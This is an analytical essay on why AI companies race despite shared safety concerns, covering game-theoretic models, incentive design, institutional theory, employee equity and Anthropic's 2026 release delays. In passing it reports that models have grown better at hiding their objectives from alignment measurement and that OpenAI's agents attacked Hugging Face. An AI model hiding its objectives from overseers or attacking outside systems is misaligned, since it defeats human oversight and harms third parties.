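A shared safety goal doesn't stop teams from racing unless each team also trusts the other's precautions. Coxon thought such distrust kept Anthropic's staff racing. Good intentions may not be enough to create that trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

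### Are AI companies in a prisoner's dilemma?

In July 2026, Axios described the labs' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues in more detail that accelerating is in a company's interest whatever its rivals do. If they hold back, it might capture the whole market, and if they accelerate, it might not survive unless it does too.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing may not be in anyone's interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms care only about profit, but a disaster would end their profits. They race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high enough. At levels of danger in between, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

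Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the AI race. He borrowed a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In his model, a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen that period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%.

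His labs race because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates and each wants the commercial prize for getting ahead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei has called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. If the prize no longer depended on speed, his labs would take 55 months and the risk would fall to 12%, even without a common rule.

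The prize could therefore explain most of the racing, but the model can't show that real labs race for this reason, because Gan had to assume how fast labs race and then set the strength of competition to match. The prize also explains much less of the difference in risk, about 39%, if he first makes each lab count all the danger it creates and then removes the prize.

In the model, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab. This result is discouraging for Pachocki, who said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace" (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same pace.

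There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple AI race. A safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players were not more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%.

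They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move just after their opponent did, with the odds nearly doubling in one analysis. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, though that result was less robust. These patterns fit the race model, but the researchers had not planned to test for them. Also, the setback in the game hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone.

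Anthropic felt similar pressure in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei called for AI progress to slow down. Within a week, people familiar with the company said it was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by one expense platform, and Anthropic's Claude Fable accounted for about 8%. Anthropic was still evaluating the new model's safety, and it could release a finished model while still wanting later progress to slow.

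In November, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait on its own. There may be practical reasons to start with a shorter wait, but a prisoner's dilemma could also explain the difference, since a company in one would accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to wait too.

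Fierce competition doesn't always make companies careless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of drug companies, which hurry to get to market but rarely skimp on safety. Regulators have to approve their drugs, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. All three pressures are much weaker for AI companies.

### Work that is easy to measure

People within a single company can also act against a goal they share. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time preparing pupils for tests and less on encouraging curiosity, even if everyone at the school values both. A stronger reward for the measurable task draws more effort away from the other.

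Managers at an AI lab can easily see benchmark scores, revenue and release dates, but it is much harder for them to see when safety work has prevented an accident. An engineer might spend a month looking for flaws in a monitoring system and find nothing, either because the system is good or because she missed something. If her colleague spends that month raising a model's coding score by five points, he is more likely to be promoted.

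Safety may also be getting harder to measure. Anthropic warned investors that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" because they have got better at hiding their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Holmström and Milgrom suggested weakening rewards for measurable results, or giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. Labs already separate some of this work by having safety teams. But executives still have to divide staff and computing power between those teams and others whose results are easier to see. Leike's complaint that his safety team at OpenAI struggled for computing power fits this account.

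Executives can also correct the imbalance. Nolan reported that by the end of November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Labs publish very little about how they decide pay and promotions, so outsiders can't tell how much the imbalance affects everyday work.

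### Policies that don't reach the work

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal policies and offices because outsiders expect them. These make an organisation look responsible, whether or not they help it do its job. When a policy gets in the way of the work, staff quietly work around it and managers avoid checking too closely. Nobody has to lie, and the people who wrote the policy may fully believe in it.

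Customers, investors and governments now expect AI companies to have safety frameworks, oversight boards and long reports. Amodei has admitted that, in Anthropic's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes this as evidence that a long report can be incomplete.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to help keep the company to its mission, may be an example of what Meyer and Rowan described. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, reported that the trust can, on paper, delay or stop a model's release. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said the trustees had no authority over day-to-day decisions, and a former employee doubted that the trust had "any meaningful power". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its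 S-1*, concluded from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A trust that has never stopped a release might be powerless or never have needed to act. Other parts of Anthropic's safety policy clearly affect its work, since the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 when the policy required them. Meyer and Rowan's theory seems to fit some of Anthropic's arrangements much better than others.

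### What employees have reason to believe

People's jobs can also influence what they believe. The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, as long as they can find reasons that seem good to them. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave people the same documents about a lawsuit and asked them to predict the judge's award. People playing the plaintiff predicted a higher award than people playing the defendant. The gap was much larger when they learned their role before reading the documents than when they learned it afterwards.

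Employees of AI companies have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO* that the sale was set to make the average employee worth more than $40 million. An employee with $40 million in shares would lose $2 million if a delay lowered the price by 5%. Early hires pull the average up, so many employees have less to lose.

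A financial stake can matter even to people who aren't greedy. Fore reported that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That greatly reduces what they personally stand to gain, but someone who plans to give shares to good causes still has a reason to want a high price.

Hiring could have a similar effect. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider (1987) argued that organisations fill up with similar people because of who applies, who gets hired and who stays. Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its shares fell to zero, according to Fore (*Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). The question may discourage people who mainly want money. It may also favour people who believe strongly in the company, and they could be the slowest to notice if it went wrong.

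Careers and shares clearly don't determine everyone's opinions. Coxon gave up unvested shares to leave Anthropic, and Hubinger publicly warned about extinction while working there. Any effect on other employees is hard to detect, because people who think Anthropic makes the world safer are more likely to join it, and would probably think so even without shares.

### Have they simply changed their minds?

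People sometimes act against an earlier position because they have learned something. Amodei considered the 2023 pause letter premature because models at the time couldn't act as coherent agents. He wrote that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Ball reports that he changed his view because AI had begun to help build its successors across the industry and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

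This looks like an honest change of mind, partly because calling for slower progress two months before selling shares could have put off investors. By contrast, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all benefited from weakening their pledges to pause. If honest revisions were equally likely to help or hurt a company, all four would help about 6% of the time (½⁴). But the four companies were watching the same events and each other, so their revisions aren't independent evidence.

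### Can a careful leader make everyone safer?

Anthropic's "calculated bet" would also explain why people who fear AI build it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of catastrophe if an ordinary lab reaches superintelligence first, and a 10% chance if a careful one does. If a careful lab joins the race and has a 40% chance of winning, the total risk falls from 30% to 22% (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%). But a strong new competitor may make every lab hurry. If hurrying adds more than eight percentage points to every lab's risk, including the careful lab's, then the careful lab raises the total risk by joining.

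Nobody knows whether Anthropic has passed that point. Amodei wrote that he believes people can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks safety would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and wants companies to pause research as soon as possible. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, but the size of Anthropic's contribution to the race matters too. Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, which Amodei wants to limit.

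The bet also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. Days before the company went public, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, Nolan reported.

### Does safety pay?

If safety is good for business, a company may not have to choose between the two. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on 30 November after it announced it was delaying its next model. It is unclear from one day's share price whether investors liked the caution or were reacting to weekend rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that its AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

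Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". Anthropic could also afford it, since by Mowshowitz's account the company already had $131 billion on hand before selling shares to the public.

Safety and sales sometimes conflict. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time to do so, according to The Straits Times. But going public at a bad time could also have lowered OpenAI's share price, so the delay wasn't clearly a sacrifice for safety.

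Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests testing whether the people with authority to pause a release can still do so after the company misses a revenue target. If they can't, safety and sales reinforce each other only when sales are good.

### What evidence would settle it?

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things.

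| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A race between companies | Labs slow down willingly once a rule also binds their rivals | They fight such a rule or try to evade it |
| Measurable work crowds out safety | Safety gets more staff and computing power when managers stop rewarding benchmark scores | Changing the rewards makes no difference |
| Policies are detached from practice | Staff deciding on releases seldom consult the safety framework | The framework stops a release that executives wanted |
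| Careers and shares shape belief | Risk estimates fall after people join a lab, but not among similar people who turned down an offer | The two groups' estimates change in the same way |
| Honest changes of mind | Revisions follow new evidence, and some of them are expensive | Almost every revision saves the company money |
| A careful leader lowers the risk | The lab eases off when an equally careful rival is ahead | It races just as hard against careful rivals |
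| Safety is good for business | Customers leave labs after safety failures | Customers ignore safety, or labs cut it when sales fall |

Independent researchers could collect some of this evidence now by asking people with job offers from AI labs for their risk estimates, then asking them again a year later. The researchers would have to allow for what employees learn at work, since someone who has seen a lab's unreleased models may have good reasons to change her estimate.

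Nolan reported that Anthropic may extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. If it extends the delay while losing customers to OpenAI, commercial interest would be a poor explanation for that decision. Resuming on time would be harder to interpret, because the company might have finished the work.
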